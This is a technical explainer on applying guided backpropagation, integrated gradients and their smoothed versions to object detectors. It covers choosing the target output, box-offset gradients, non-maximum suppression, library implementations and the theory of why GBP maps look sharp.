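# Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and their smoothed versions as explanations of object detectors

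## Object detectors, gradients and pixel maps

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence. Self-driving cars, medical imaging and text recognition all use detectors. The output gives each object's position and class, but not which pixels led the network to predict them. Researchers compute saliency maps to identify those pixels. A saliency map is an image whose values show how important each input pixel is to one number in the output.

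Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both compute a pixel map from the network's derivatives. Each has a smoothed version, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Most early work applied these methods to image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Detectors are harder to explain because one photograph can yield a dozen detections, each consisting of several numbers. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) makes the main direct comparison of the four methods on detectors, using three well-known networks, SSD512, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0.

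### From an image to a list of boxes

Given a photograph of a dog jumping for a frisbee, a detector might return two detections, a large box labeled "dog" with confidence 0.95 and a small box labeled "frisbee" with confidence 0.80. Each box has four coordinates, for its left, top, right and bottom edges. The detector also computes a probability for every class for each box, and the most probable class becomes the label. The frisbee detection alone therefore has at least five numbers to explain, and Padmanabhan and colleagues compute a separate map for each.

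To arrive at two boxes, the network starts from thousands of anchor boxes, which are preset boxes of various sizes and shapes that tile the image, and it scores and adjusts all of them. *EfficientDet* (Tan, Pang and Le, 2019) divides detectors into two-stage detectors, which have a separate step for proposing regions, and one-stage detectors, which do not.

SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, is a one-stage design. Its backbone, which turns pixels into features, is the image classifier VGG16 without its last layers. The backbone and some extra layers produce feature maps, grids of numbers in which each cell summarises a patch of the image. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) attaches four or six anchor boxes to every cell of several such grids. For each anchor box, the network outputs one score per class and four offsets. Two offsets move the centre, in units of the anchor's width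 and height, and two change the size on a logarithmic scale. If an anchor is 100 pixels wide and the object is 120 pixels wide with its centre 10 pixels further right, the correct offsets are 0.1 for the horizontal position of the centre and log 1.2, about 0.18, for the width.

Coarser grids have larger anchor boxes, so the detections of the dog and the frisbee may well come from different layers of the network. SSD512, the version for images of 512 by 512 pixels, has 24,564 anchor boxes. Each box has 21 class scores (20 object classes and background) and four offsets, so the network outputs about 614,000 numbers for one photograph.

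Padmanabhan and colleagues chose EfficientDet-D0 because it is also a one-stage detector and takes images of the same size. Its backbone is EfficientNet-B0. A feature network between the backbone and the predictions mixes coarse and fine feature maps in both directions, using learned weights for each map. Two small networks, one predicting classes and the other boxes, then run over all five levels of the result. The detector has only 3.9 million parameters.

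*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. In the first, a small region proposal network slides over the backbone's feature map, with nine anchor boxes at each position (three sizes in three shapes), or roughly 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. The network adjusts each anchor and scores only whether it contains an object. The best few hundred proposals go to the second stage, which pools the features inside each one, picks a class and refines the box. Ren and colleagues used VGG16 and a smaller network as backbones, while Padmanabhan and colleagues used the much deeper ResNet101.

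In a two-stage detector, the position of a proposal also depends on the pixels, so a complete derivative of the final box includes a part that runs through the proposal's coordinates. Ren and colleagues describe a training scheme that ignores this part and still gives close results. Code that computes saliency maps for a two-stage detector has to either include this part or drop it.

All three detectors produce many near-copies of the same box, which a step called non-maximum suppression removes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. SSD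 deletes the lower-scoring of two same-class boxes when their IoU is above 0.45, so it would keep only one of these. Faster R-CNN sets the limit for its proposals at 0.7, so it would keep both. In SSD, this step selects boxes without changing their scores or coordinates. Each remaining detection therefore comes from one anchor box, whose scores and offsets are the outputs of ordinary differentiable layers.

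### Gradients and the backward pass

Choose one of those output numbers as the target score $S$; which one to choose is a question of its own. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the image $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each colour value of each pixel:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}, \dots\right)$$

An entry of 2 means that a tiny increase in that value raises the score by twice that increase. For a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, the list has 786,432 entries.

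A single backward pass computes the derivatives of the target score with respect to all the pixels. It starts at the score and works back towards the image layer by layer, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to change the weights. To make a saliency map, one keeps the weights fixed and continues the pass to the pixels.

One kind of layer needs special attention. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers by zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. On the backward pass it acts as a gate, letting the signal through unchanged where $z$ was positive and stopping it where $z$ was negative. A network with two pixels is enough to see this. Let

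$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad S = 2h_1 + 5h_2.$$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so $S = 2$. The gate at $h_2$ is shut, so its weight of 5 has no effect. The gate at $h_1$ is open and gives the gradient $(2, -4)$. A modest increase in one pixel, from $x_2 = 1$ to $x_2 = 1.6$, shuts both gates and reduces the gradient to $(0, 0)$, which leaves no explanation for either pixel.

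Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned such gradients into saliency maps for deep image classifiers. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. Close to any given image, a deep network's score is approximately a weighted sum, with the gradient as its weights. To get one value per pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels. The maps contained information about the object's position. A simple procedure that turned them into boxes reached an error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained without any boxes.

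This simple recipe still leaves choices that change the resulting map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that dropping the gradient's sign makes sense for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a bright ball on a dark background gives a positive one. They also cap the highest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

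A pixel's gradient measures how the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which can differ a good deal from how much the pixel contributed to the score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is therefore imprecise in describing a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

A raw gradient map tends to be speckled, with somewhat denser speckle over the object. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed the pixel values of one photograph in a random direction. The total change was too small for a person to see, and an image classifier labeled the photograph correctly throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel still varied widely. They conjectured that much of the speckle comes from such local jumps. Networks built on ReLUs are prone to these jumps because the slope can change wherever a ReLU switches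 on or off. They left open the possibility that the scattered pixels do matter to the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still lists the matter as uncertain.

Saturation is a separate problem for gradient maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the function rises from 0 to 0.993, so the input accounts for nearly the whole output. But the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show the input as close to irrelevant. Smoothing over a small neighbourhood does little to correct this, because the curve is nearly flat around that point.

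The network also affects how clean a map is. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) attributes the noise to the network's architecture, particularly that of ReLU networks. Adversarial training, which uses images with small, deliberately misleading changes, gives sparser gradient maps. Lunk, Garreau and Krasnopolsky (2026) derive this effect mathematically for two-layer networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. A clean map may therefore result as much from the network's training as from the explanation method.

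### The four methods and the alternatives

Guided backpropagation (GBP), which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass so that every ReLU also blocks negative gradients. Integrated gradients (IG), from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Smoothed guided backpropagation (SGBP) uses the SmoothGrad technique, also from 2017, to average the GBP maps of noisy copies of the image. Smoothed integrated gradients (SIG) does the same with IG maps.

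Other methods also produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM uses gradients too, but computes them only back to a late feature map, so its heatmap is coarser. Some newer detectors contain attention layers, whose weights can be plotted directly, though researchers dispute whether those weights explain anything. Masking methods such as D-RISE work without gradients by repeatedly hiding random parts of the image, rerunning the detector and recording how the detection changes.

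Padmanabhan and colleagues preferred gradients partly for their speed, since masking requires running the detector many times. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, agree that gradient methods are fast but object that they need access to the network's internals and do not directly measure how a region affects the output. Their method uses masking to search for the regions that matter.

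### What a user wants from the map

One use of these maps is debugging. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a case where EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat. They computed maps for the mistaken detection and saw what looked like a long tail, which they took as the reason for the error. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a person's reading of a picture. The next step would be to edit that part of the image and see whether the label changes.

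Another use is to check that the detector relied on the object and not on its surroundings. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) reports that features of a dog contributed to a frisbee detection by YOLOv6, a one-stage detector. When the researchers painted the dog out of the photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. For surfboards, the same paper identifies a likely source of such dependence in the training data, where 97% of the surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of the people appear with a surfboard. Removing person features hurt surfboard detections more than removing surfboard features hurt person detections.

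Relying on an object's surroundings can help a detector. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, describes how context helps to identify a half-hidden object and narrows down where to search. But this reliance can cause problems when the surroundings change. *ContextShift* (2026) put objects from the COCO photograph collection on new backgrounds and found that detectors formed fewer candidate boxes, and that low confidence did not account for most of the missed objects. So if a frisbee's map highlights the dog, and the map is right, the user learns something about when the detector may fail.

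### Plausible, faithful and dependent on the model

Asking whether the map is right can mean asking whether it looks sensible, whether it picks out the pixels that drove the output, or whether it depends on what the network learned. People easily confuse these three questions.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction also applies to images. Suppose a map for the YOLOv6 frisbee detection had highlighted only the frisbee. Most viewers would have found it plausible, but it would have been unfaithful, because the model did not detect the frisbee without the dog. A map with a bright patch on the dog would have looked like a mistake but been more faithful. Jacovi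 and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Gu and colleagues argue that testing a map's faithfulness requires changing the image and measuring the model's response, because inspecting the map alone is not enough. The test usually removes or adds pixels in the order the map ranks them. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the test gives a score, and one map can be more faithful than another without being fully faithful.

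A different experiment tests whether the map depends on the model, by randomizing the network's weights and computing the map again. If the map stays the same, the method explains nothing about the model. Adebayo and colleagues reported this in 2018, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it as a general requirement for explanations. The check is needed because a plain edge filter would trace the dog and the frisbee in the photograph crisply without using any detector. Passing it is only a minimum, since a map can change completely with the weights and still rank the pixels badly.

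## Choosing which detector output to explain

A saliency map explains one number, so the user first has to pick one of the five or more that make up a detection: the class score, or the left, top, right or bottom edge, written $x_{\min}$, $y_{\min}$, $x_{\max}$ and $y_{\max}$. Padmanabhan and colleagues treat every explanation method as a function $\mathrm{expl}(x, \hat{y})$ of the image $x$ and a single output $\hat{y}$. For the class, they find the most probable class $k$ and explain its logit $\hat{l}_k$, the score before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

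$$k = \arg\max_i \hat{c}_i, \quad \hat{c} = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{l}), \quad e_{\mathrm{cls}} = \mathrm{expl}(x, \hat{l}_k)$$

For the box they compute four more maps, one for each box coordinate, such as $\mathrm{expl}(x, \hat{x}_{\min})$. The network outputs offsets from an anchor box, so they convert these to normalised image coordinates, which run from 0 to 1, before taking the gradient. Using the probability or the raw offsets instead would give different maps.

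### Logit or probability

The softmax probability of class $k$ is $p_k = e^{l_k} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Big(\nabla l_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla l_j\Big).$$

Suppose only two classes matter, with probabilities of 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat. The gradient of the dog probability is then $0.0475\,(\nabla l_{\mathrm{dog}} - \nabla l_{\mathrm{cat}})$. A patch of fur that raises both logits equally appears in the logit map, which shows what raises the dog score, but not in the probability map, which shows what favours dog over cat.

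The factor in front is $p(1-p)$, which falls to about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. This is the saturation problem again, and using the logit avoids the part of it that softmax causes. In a single map, the factor changes only the overall brightness. When a method averages gradients over many copies of an image, the factor also changes how much each copy counts. A copy with a probability of 0.5, where the detector is undecided, has a factor of 0.25 and counts about five times as much as one with a probability of 0.95.

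Explaining the logit also has a weakness, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Two networks could give identical probabilities on every image and still have different logit maps if one adds the same image-dependent amount to all its logits. Some detectors pass each logit $l$ through its own sigmoid instead of a shared softmax. Each probability $p$ then depends only on its own logit, so $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla l$, and a plain gradient map has the same pattern for the logit and the probability.

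### From offsets to a box edge

Take an anchor box with centre $x_a$ and width $w_a$, for which the network predicts a shift $t_x$ and a size change $t_w$. The centre of the predicted box is $x_a + w_a t_x$ and its width is $w = w_a e^{t_w}$. The left edge lies half a width to the left of the centre:

$$x_{\min} = x_a + w_a t_x - \tfrac{1}{2} w_a e^{t_w}$$

The anchor does not depend on the image, so only the two offsets have gradients. The derivative of $e^{t_w}$ is $e^{t_w}\nabla t_w$, and $w_a e^{t_w}$ is just $w$, which gives

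$$\nabla x_{\min} = w_a \nabla t_x - \tfrac{1}{2} w \nabla t_w.$$

The right edge has a plus sign in place of the minus. The top and bottom edges follow the same pattern with heights.

Take the earlier example of an anchor 100 pixels wide, with $t_x = 0.1$ and $t_w = \log 1.2$, and centre the anchor at 200. The predicted box, 120 pixels wide, then runs from 150 to 270. Now take two image pixels with different derivatives:

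| | $\partial t_x$ | $\partial t_w$ | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14 | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 |
| Second pixel | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.06 − 0.06 = 0 | 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 |

The second pixel moves the centre to the right and widens the box, and at the left edge the two effects cancel. A map of either raw offset would still highlight this pixel, so the offsets have to be converted to coordinates before the gradient is taken. Normalising the coordinates matters much less, because on an image 512 pixels wide it divides the whole map by 512 without changing its pattern.

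The sign of a coordinate map shows only which way an edge moves, whereas a positive value in a class map means the pixel supports the class. A positive value for $x_{\min}$ means that brightening the pixel moves the left edge to the right, which makes the box narrower if the right edge stays put. The choice of sign affects guided backpropagation in particular, because the method discards negative signals. Measuring the left edge from the right-hand side of the image would flip every sign at the start of the backward pass and could produce a different map for the same edge.

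Implementations add constants to the formula. Debian's packaged copy of the box code in the PyTorch library torchvision, *_utils.py*, divides each offset by a fixed weight. If the weights are 10 for the shift and 5 for the size, applying the plain formula to the raw outputs gives the width term half its proper strength relative to the centre term. The code also caps the size offsets at $\log(1000/16)$, so a box cannot be more than 62.5 times as wide as its anchor. Above the cap, the width term has no gradient.

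Clipping at the image border is more likely to cause problems. If the dog is partly out of the picture, the network may predict −3 for its left edge, which the code then clips to 0. A small change in the pixels leaves the clipped value at 0, so the gradient is zero and the map for that edge is blank. Explaining the coordinate from before clipping avoids this.

### Where the gradient stops

Non-maximum suppression returns the list indices of the boxes it keeps, and these indices have no useful derivative. The usual solution is to run the detector once, note which anchor box produced the detection of interest, and hold that choice fixed. The code also selects the most probable class once and then explains that class's logit. The resulting map explains the score and edges of the chosen box, but not why non-maximum suppression kept it over a high-scoring neighbour.

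In Faster R-CNN a proposal takes the anchor's place in the formula, and its centre $x_p$ and width $w_p$ have gradients of their own:

$$\nabla x_{\min} = w_p \nabla t_x - \tfrac{1}{2} w \nabla t_w + \nabla x_p + \big(t_x - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{t_w}\big)\nabla w_p$$

With the offsets from the example above, the bracket equals 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the last two terms sum to the gradient of the proposal's left edge. If the first stage placed the box well and the second stage barely moved it, these terms may account for much of the explanation.

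The torchvision code in Debian's *rpn.py* drops these terms by cutting the gradient before it builds the proposals, with a comment that Faster R-CNN does not propagate gradients through them. CoCalc's copy of the implementation that Padmanabhan and colleagues list for their Faster R-CNN cuts the gradient where the proposal determines which features to crop, but not where the code combines the proposal with the second-stage offsets. Their coordinate maps may therefore include the proposal terms, in which case a torchvision user would get different maps from the same weights. Class maps do not have this problem because the class logit depends on the proposal only through the crop, where both implementations cut the gradient.

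It is not obvious which version is better. If changing a pixel shifts the proposal one pixel to the right, the second stage receives a slightly different crop and may well move the box back. Neither version differentiates through the crop, so both miss this correction. Including the proposal terms could therefore overstate the pixel's effect, and leaving them out could understate it. Changing the pixel and rerunning the detector would show which version is more accurate for a given image.

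### Following one detection across altered images

Integrated gradients, smoothing, and deletion and insertion tests all run the detector on altered copies of the image. This requires a rule for which output on each copy corresponds to the original detection. One option is to read the outputs of the original anchor box. Another is to run the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, and look for a final box that resembles the original one.

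Padmanabhan and colleagues used both rules in their deletion and insertion tests. Their matching rule requires the same class and an IoU above 0.9. If no box qualifies, they record a class probability of zero or a large displacement, depending on which they are tracking. The two rules can give very different results. In a screenshot of their software, with the 80% of pixels that the map ranked highest removed, SSD512 returned no detections, but the original anchor still produced a box of about 404 by 375 pixels with a confidence of 0.003.

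An IoU of 0.9 is a strict limit, especially for small objects. A box of 100 by 100 pixels can shift sideways by 5 pixels and still match, with an IoU of 0.905, but a shift of 6 pixels gives 0.887 and counts as a disappearance. For a frisbee of 20 by 20 pixels, a shift of 2 pixels is too much.

The fixed anchor is the better choice for computing gradient maps because its logits and offsets exist for every image and change continuously with the pixels. Under the matching rule, the target score jumps whenever the match passes to another anchor, and it has no natural value when nothing matches, which is probably the case for the black image from which integrated gradients often starts. However, a neighbouring anchor may have the best box for the dog on some noisy copies, and the fixed anchor's average then includes gradients from a box that the detector would have discarded. This problem can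 arise on any noisy copy used by smoothing tools for detectors, such as ODSmoothGrad.

The fixed rule also works when a detector returns no final detections. Padmanabhan and colleagues followed an SSD model through its training, and its early versions returned none. For these versions, the researchers explained the outputs of the box that the fully trained model later used.

In Faster R-CNN, the same row number in the second stage can refer to different regions, because the region proposal network ranks its proposals by score. Row 12 may be the dog on one copy of the image and the lawn on the next. One remedy is to pass the same proposal coordinates to the second stage for every copy. This also agrees with the torchvision gradient, which treats the proposal as a constant.

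### Detectors with queries instead of anchors

Padmanabhan and colleagues left transformer detectors for future work. DETR, the best-known early design, has no anchor boxes. It starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called queries, and each query produces class scores and one box, described by its centre, width $w$ and height. If $x_c$ is the horizontal coordinate of the centre, the left edge is $x_{\min} = x_c - \tfrac{1}{2}w$, as computed by the box utilities in the Python package discopat. Its gradient is $\nabla x_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla w$, which is simpler than before because it has no anchor width or exponential.

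With DETR, the user holds the query number fixed. An anchor has a set place in the image, but a query is only loosely tied to one, so a different query may detect the dog when the image changes. Fixing the query is therefore a less reliable way to follow the same object than fixing the anchor. However, DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression, because its queries exchange information inside the network, which learns to avoid duplicates. The gradient can pass through that exchange, so a map for DETR can include some of what led one query, and not the others, to detect the dog.

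### Wrong labels and missed objects

When a detector labels a dog as a cat, a user can explain the cat logit to see which pixels raised the score for the wrong label, or the dog logit to see which raised the score for the right one. Padmanabhan and colleagues allow either. To see why cat scored higher than dog, the user can explain the difference, $l_{\mathrm{cat}} - l_{\mathrm{dog}}$, which cancels evidence common to both, such as fur. For a box in the wrong place, the target is the misplaced edge. The Faster R-CNN code on CoCalc predicts separate offsets for every class, so the edges of the mislabelled dog's box come from the cat offsets, and a map of the dog offsets would explain a box the detector did not output.

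A missed object has no detection to explain, but the network still computed outputs for every anchor box around it. Padmanabhan and colleagues take the output box closest to the annotated object and explain the logit of the correct class. This requires annotated images. They used PASCAL VOC 2012 and matched its class names to those of COCO ("sofa" to "couch", for example).

When a detector misses an object, the scores of the nearest box indicate why. For one missed motorcycle, EfficientDet-D0 gave the nearest box a motorcycle score of 0.13, well below the threshold of 0.5. In another image, SSD512 missed a person because the nearest box had "background" as its top class and "person" second. The background logit, or the difference between the background and person logits, would be a reasonable target to explain. A detector can also miss an object because a neighbouring box of the same class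 suppressed a good one. The map of the suppressed box would then look normal, because the overlap between the boxes caused the miss.

"Closest" is also imprecise. The box with the highest IoU may have a score of 0.02 for the correct class while one a few pixels away has 0.4, and their maps can differ, so it helps to report which rule picked the box.

### How current software builds the target score

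Two current software packages combine the class and the four edges into one number by default. Xplique, a library of explanation methods, takes its formula from the masking method D-RISE and multiplies three terms:

$$s = \mathrm{IoU}(b_{\mathrm{ref}}, b) \times o \times \frac{c_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot c}{\lVert c_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Here $b$ is the current box, $o$ is the probability that it contains any object, and $c$ is its list of class probabilities. The reference values $b_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ come from the detection under study. The last term is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. Three variants leave out some of the terms.

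The formula suits masking, where the score falls as the detection changes. It is an awkward target for a plain gradient. In the library's own example the reference is the detector's prediction on the same image, so the IoU and the cosine are both 1, their maximum. The cosine has a smooth peak there, and its gradient is zero. That leaves the following:

| Xplique setting | Score | Plain gradient on the original image |
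|---|---|---|
| Whole detection | IoU × $o$ × cosine | $\nabla o + o\,\nabla\mathrm{IoU}$ |
| Box position | IoU | $\nabla\mathrm{IoU}$ |
| Box probability | IoU × $o$ | $\nabla o + o\,\nabla\mathrm{IoU}$ |
| Box class | IoU × cosine | $\nabla\mathrm{IoU}$ |

The class setting gives the same map as the position setting and contains no information about the class. The position map is also doubtful, because the IoU has a sharp corner at its peak and therefore no derivative there. For a box 100 pixels wide, moving one edge by a pixel in either direction lowers the IoU to about 0.99. The value the software returns for the derivative depends on how it breaks ties between equal edges, and can be the relative change in the box's area, the negative of that change, or zero.

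A user can avoid this by setting the reference class list to 1 for dog and 0 for everything else, which gives the cosine a gradient again, or by writing a custom operator that returns a logit or a box edge. A plain gradient needs no matching because it does not perturb the image. The documentation says this of gradient methods in general, but integrated gradients and smoothing do perturb the image. On their altered copies, the IoU and the cosine do have gradients, but both measure similarity to the original detection, so a pixel that raises the dog's probability from 0.95 to 0.99 slightly lowers the cosine.

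Xplique also expects a model without non-maximum suppression and with a separate object probability for each box. SSD doesn't output an object probability, so its user has to write a wrapper that constructs one, perhaps from the background score. If the user explains several boxes at once, the library averages their maps.

The second package, RAITAP, runs explanation methods from the Captum library on detectors such as Faster R-CNN and SSD, and produces one map per box. RAITAP's *Detection knobs* describes a single number to explain for each box, with no option to select a class logit or an edge. A prediction on an altered image counts fully towards this number if it has the same label as the original box and an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. Below that threshold the number "smoothly degrades" so that gradients still exist, but the documentation gives no formula. The 0.5 threshold is much looser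 than the 0.9 used by Padmanabhan and colleagues. With it, a box 100 pixels wide can move sideways by 33 pixels and still count fully.

By default, RAITAP explains at most five boxes per image, each with at least 0.5 confidence. A worked example, RAITAP's *Object detection · Faster R-CNN · DetectionMetrics*, applies integrated gradients to dashcam pictures with eight steps per box and at most three boxes. It describes the IoU setting differently, as a way to remove overlapping boxes before the explanation starts. Anyone publishing a map from this tool should first check the code to see which number the map explains.

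## Computing guided backpropagation maps

Once the user has chosen a target score, guided backpropagation (GBP) needs one forward pass, which stores the value $z$ that enters each ReLU, and one backward pass. The backward pass differs from that of the plain gradient only at the ReLUs. If $R$ is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, GBP passes on

$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

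The plain gradient uses only the condition on $z$, so guided backpropagation requires only a small change to the code. TorchRay, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, sets the signal to zero where the ReLU's input was negative, then sets any remaining negative values to zero.

The signal $R$ is a sum over all the units above, and GBP clips this sum rather than each term. If one unit sends back 5 and another −3, the ReLU receives 2 and passes it on. Negative contributions can therefore still weaken the signal, and GBP sets it to zero when they outweigh the positive ones.

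A GBP map can also contain negative values, because no ReLU lies between the first layer's weights and the pixels. In the earlier two-pixel network, $S = 2h_1 + 5h_2$, the signal reaching $h_1$ is 2 at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. GBP passes it through, so the map is $(2, -4)$, the same as the gradient.

### Three rules for a ReLU

GBP grew out of DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). DeconvNet starts from one unit in a feature map, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by undoing the pooling, applying a ReLU to the signal and filtering it. It passes $R$ on whenever $R > 0$, regardless of $z$. Information about the particular image enters only through the max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window and whose positions DeconvNet must record.

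The network in *Striving for Simplicity* had no max-pooling, and DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the two conditions in GBP. To compare the methods fairly, they added max-pooling to the trained network. GBP gave sharp pictures with or without the recorded positions of the maxima, while DeconvNet failed without them. The researchers wanted to show what pattern activates a unit, and they judged the pictures by eye. They also state that neither method computes a true gradient.

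A small network shows how the three rules differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At $(1, 1)$ both ReLUs are active and $f = 4 - 3 = 1$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$. On the backward pass, a signal of 2 reaches the first ReLU and a signal of −3 reaches the second. GBP blocks the −3 and passes the 2 to both pixels, so its map is $(2, 2)$. The map makes both pixels look like equally strong support for the score, although raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9.

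| | Map at (1, 1) | Map at (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −1) | (0, −3) |
| DeconvNet | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| GBP | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

Negative inputs like the −2 are common, because detectors often subtract an average colour from the image. At $(-2, 1)$ the first ReLU outputs zero, and the only active path to the score has a negative weight. GBP therefore returns a blank map, although the second pixel strongly affects the score. DeconvNet gives the same map at both inputs, because without pooling its rule doesn't depend on the image.

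### The sign of the target score

Reversing the sign of a target score reverses the sign of its gradient map without changing the pattern, but it can change the pattern of a GBP map. For $-f$ at $(1, 1)$, the signals at the two ReLUs are −2 and 3, so GBP blocks the first and passes the second. The resulting map is $(0, 3)$, whereas reversing the sign of the map for $f$ would give $(-2, -2)$.

In a network with a single layer of ReLUs, subtracting the second map from the first gives the gradient, here $(2, 2) - (0, 3) = (2, -1)$. In a deeper network, GBP clips the signal at every layer, so the difference generally doesn't equal the gradient.

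The choice of sign is natural for a class logit but less clear for the difference between two logits. GBP maps of $l_{\mathrm{cat}} - l_{\mathrm{dog}}$ and $l_{\mathrm{dog}} - l_{\mathrm{cat}}$ can highlight different pixels, so a user explaining why a dog was mislabelled as a cat should state which order they used.

For box edges the sign is only a convention, yet the rule treats left and right edges differently. With the earlier anchor box, 100 pixels wide, and a predicted box 120 pixels wide, the backward pass for the left edge starts with a signal of 100 at the shift $t_x$ and −60 at the size change $t_w$. For the right edge the signals are 100 and 60. If a feature in the last hidden layer has a weight of 0.01 in $t_w$ and none in $t_x$, raising it by 1 widens the box about its centre and moves each edge outwards by 0.6 pixels. The signal that reaches the feature is −0.6 for the left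 edge and 0.6 for the right. GBP therefore drops the feature from the left-edge map, because the signal is negative, and keeps it in the right-edge map, although the feature moves both edges equally far.

Image coordinates increase rightwards and downwards from the top left corner. At the last hidden layer, the maps for the left and top edges therefore keep features that move those edges inwards, while the maps for the right and bottom edges keep features that move them outwards. A difference between the left-edge and right-edge maps may result from this coordinate convention.

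This is deduced from the rule rather than measured. Comparing the GBP maps for $x_{\min}$ and $-x_{\min}$ would show how much it matters for a given detector, and requires only one more backward pass. A single GBP map of an edge covers only one of the two directions. Showing both maps, or adding their absolute values, would remove the dependence on the convention.

### Why the maps look sharp

GBP maps tend to show clean outlines where gradient maps show speckle. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attribute the outlines to the image itself. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and one fully connected layer that outputs the class logits. All its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. As the number of filters grows, the GBP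 map of any logit approaches a copy of the input image. On the same network, the plain gradient and DeconvNet give random noise.

The argument runs through one small patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w_i$ has an open ReLU at that patch only if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, which means that it resembles the patch at least slightly. If $V_i$ is the weight from that filter to the logit, GBP averages the open filters with weights $\max(V_i, 0)$. For many filters, and with $c$ as the standard deviation of the random weights,

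$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)]\; \mathbb{E}\big[w\, \mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The components perpendicular to the patch cancel across the filters with open ReLUs, leaving a vector that points along the patch. Putting the vectors for all patches back in place gives a picture of the image. The formula no longer depends on the class. The plain gradient uses $V_i$ instead of $\max(V_i, 0)$, and since $V_i$ averages to zero, only noise remains. DeconvNet keeps the positive weights but also includes the filters with closed ReLUs, so its filters point in every direction and average to zero too.

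*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates this with eight filters in two dimensions. For a numerical example of such a case, let the image be $(1, 0)$ and let eight filters of length 1 be spaced 45 degrees apart. The four with open ReLUs point at −67.5, −22.5, 22.5 and 67.5 degrees from the image, and their weights to the logit are 1, −1, 1 and −1. GBP adds the filters at −67.5 and 22.5 degrees, which gives $(1.31, -0.54)$, 22.5 degrees from the image. The plain gradient also subtracts the other two, which gives $(0, -1.08)$, at a right angle to the image.

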